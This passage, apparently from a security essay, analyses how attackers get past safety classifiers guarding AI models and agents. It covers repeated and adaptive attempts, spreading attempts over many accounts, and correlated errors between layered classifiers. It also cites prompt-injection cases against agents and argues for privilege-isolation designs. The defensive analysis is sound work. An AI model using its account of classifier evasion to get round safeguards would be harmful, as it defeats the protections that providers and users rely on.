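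Real attempts are seldom independent. If a classifier always gives the same text the same verdict, an attacker gains nothing by resending a blocked request. Its misses can also be concentrated in certain subjects. Suppose the classifier misses 10% of attempts on half of all forbidden subjects and none on the other half. The average miss rate is still 5%, but an attacker with one randomly chosen subject and 20 attempts now succeeds with probability 44%.

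An attacker who learns from refusals is more likely to succeed than the formula suggests. If the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the chance of succeeding within 20 attempts is about 96%. After the first success, the attacker may also be able to reuse the wording or give it to other people until the provider notices.

Suspending accounts limits the number of attempts. If the provider closes an account after three blocked requests, an attacker whose independent attempts each have a 5% chance of success has a 14% chance of succeeding before losing the account. With seven accounts, the attacker gets 21 attempts and the probability rises to 66%. Suspension therefore works best when new accounts are hard to get, and identity checks make them harder to get. Suspension also has to happen quickly, because an attacker may make thousands of attempts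 before a reviewer who looks at flagged accounts once a day closes the account.

False alarms limit how strict the provider can be. Someone who sends 3,000 legitimate requests, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has a 58% chance of being flagged at least three times. A rule that closed accounts after three flags would eventually remove many of the service's most active honest users. The provider could count only flags within a short period or have a person review them first, but either change would let attackers make more attempts before losing their accounts.

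### Conditions that preserve isolation

Classifiers can still be part of a system with strong isolation if their errors cannot give anyone extra privileges. For a user u who sends text x, a system could grant:

```
granted(u, x) = entitled(u) ∩ allowed(x)
```

Here entitled(u) is the set of privileges that user u is permitted to have, according to records the user cannot write to, and allowed(x) is the set that the classifier leaves available after reading text x. The system grants only the privileges in both sets (∩), so whatever the user writes, they cannot get a privilege outside entitled(u).

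Suppose a bank's assistant lets a logged-in customer view their own accounts and make payments of up to £500. A classifier can suspend payments if a conversation looks like fraud. A fraudster with the customer's password might fool the classifier and send £500, but nothing they typed would give them access to another customer's account.

The simplest way to preserve isolation is for the selector to read only trusted state, such as a login, an administrator's setting or seL4's fixed schedule. An attacker's text then cannot affect which privilege domain applies. CaMeL comes close to this for an agent's choice of tools, because its planning model finishes before anything reads untrusted data. Deployed access tiers use trusted state by tying looser safeguards to an approved account, but someone can steal the account or an approved user can misuse it. Records may also be wrong, as when FIDES treated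 a payment's amount as trusted although the sender had chosen it. Even when the selector chooses the right domain, hostile text can still mislead the agent, because the agent decides how to use its privileges.

Where the system needs to respond to content, the classifier should be able to remove privileges but never add them. A missed attack then leaves the requester with the privileges they started with. An attacker may still benefit from a removal. In Safin and colleagues' tests, a forged document led a validating agent to block most of the legitimate tasks. Hostile text could lead Progent to narrow a payment policy until it permitted only the attacker's account. Removing a permission can even weaken security directly, as the CrackArmor researchers showed when they gained root access by preventing `sudo` from dropping its privileges.

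A classifier that only removes privileges is not enough if the requester starts with too many. Fable's classifiers work this way, and a request they miss still reaches the restricted abilities. The most privileged domain that the text can reach should therefore be one the requester is allowed to use. The National Cyber Security Centre advises assuming that an attacker may be able to use every tool the model can call, which leads to the same conclusion.

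For an agent, "requester" has to include everyone whose text can influence the choice. If a user is allowed to pay from either of two accounts, the user's words can safely determine which one is used, but text from a recipe page shouldn't. Even when every option is permitted, an attacker may run up costs or combine several permitted actions into a harmful result, as in Glukhov and colleagues' example.

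The surest way to withhold a privilege is to leave it out of the system that handles the request. The provider can keep a confidential file off the model's machine, give the agent no payment tool or key, or serve a model whose weights lack the restricted ability. A classifier error then cannot grant the privilege. It can still be hard to confirm that something is absent. Gradient routing, for instance, can leave traces of restricted knowledge in a model's weights. A file may be absent from one machine but available through a search tool. If two systems share hardware, timing may leak information from one to the other.

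### When a rate is good enough

These conditions exclude many useful services, and some people reasonably prefer a system that fails occasionally. Glukhov and colleagues point out that people who work in computer security often use measures such as access controls and user monitoring to manage problems they cannot solve completely. Even Murray and colleagues accept some leakage through timing and advise designers to reduce it according to the risk. A provider can treat classifiers the same way by using several, watching for repeated attempts and responding when an attempt succeeds.

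Layering classifiers can reduce the error rate considerably. If each of three classifiers misses 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, all three miss about one attack in 8,000. But classifiers trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes. If an attack that gets past the first has an even chance of getting past each of the others, about one attack in 80 gets past all three.

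For many services, a classifier that misses some attacks would be acceptable. Suppose an online shop's assistant can approve refunds of up to £50 and receives 1,000 fraudulent claims a month. If its classifier misses 5% of them, the shop loses at most £2,500 a month. Paying staff to check every claim, honest or fraudulent, could easily cost more. The shop can also count its losses, close the accounts involved and improve the classifier. Much of the safety comes from the £50 limit, which ordinary software enforces regardless of what the customer writes.

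The argument is weaker when one success causes most of the harm. A company can't take back a secret once an attacker has it, and people can copy a working exploit indefinitely. Monitoring may identify whoever obtained it, but only afterwards. In such cases a provider should judge a classifier by the chance that any attacker ever succeeds, across all the accounts attackers can open and the attempts they can make. If the provider can't tolerate even one success, unapproved users should not have access to the ability.
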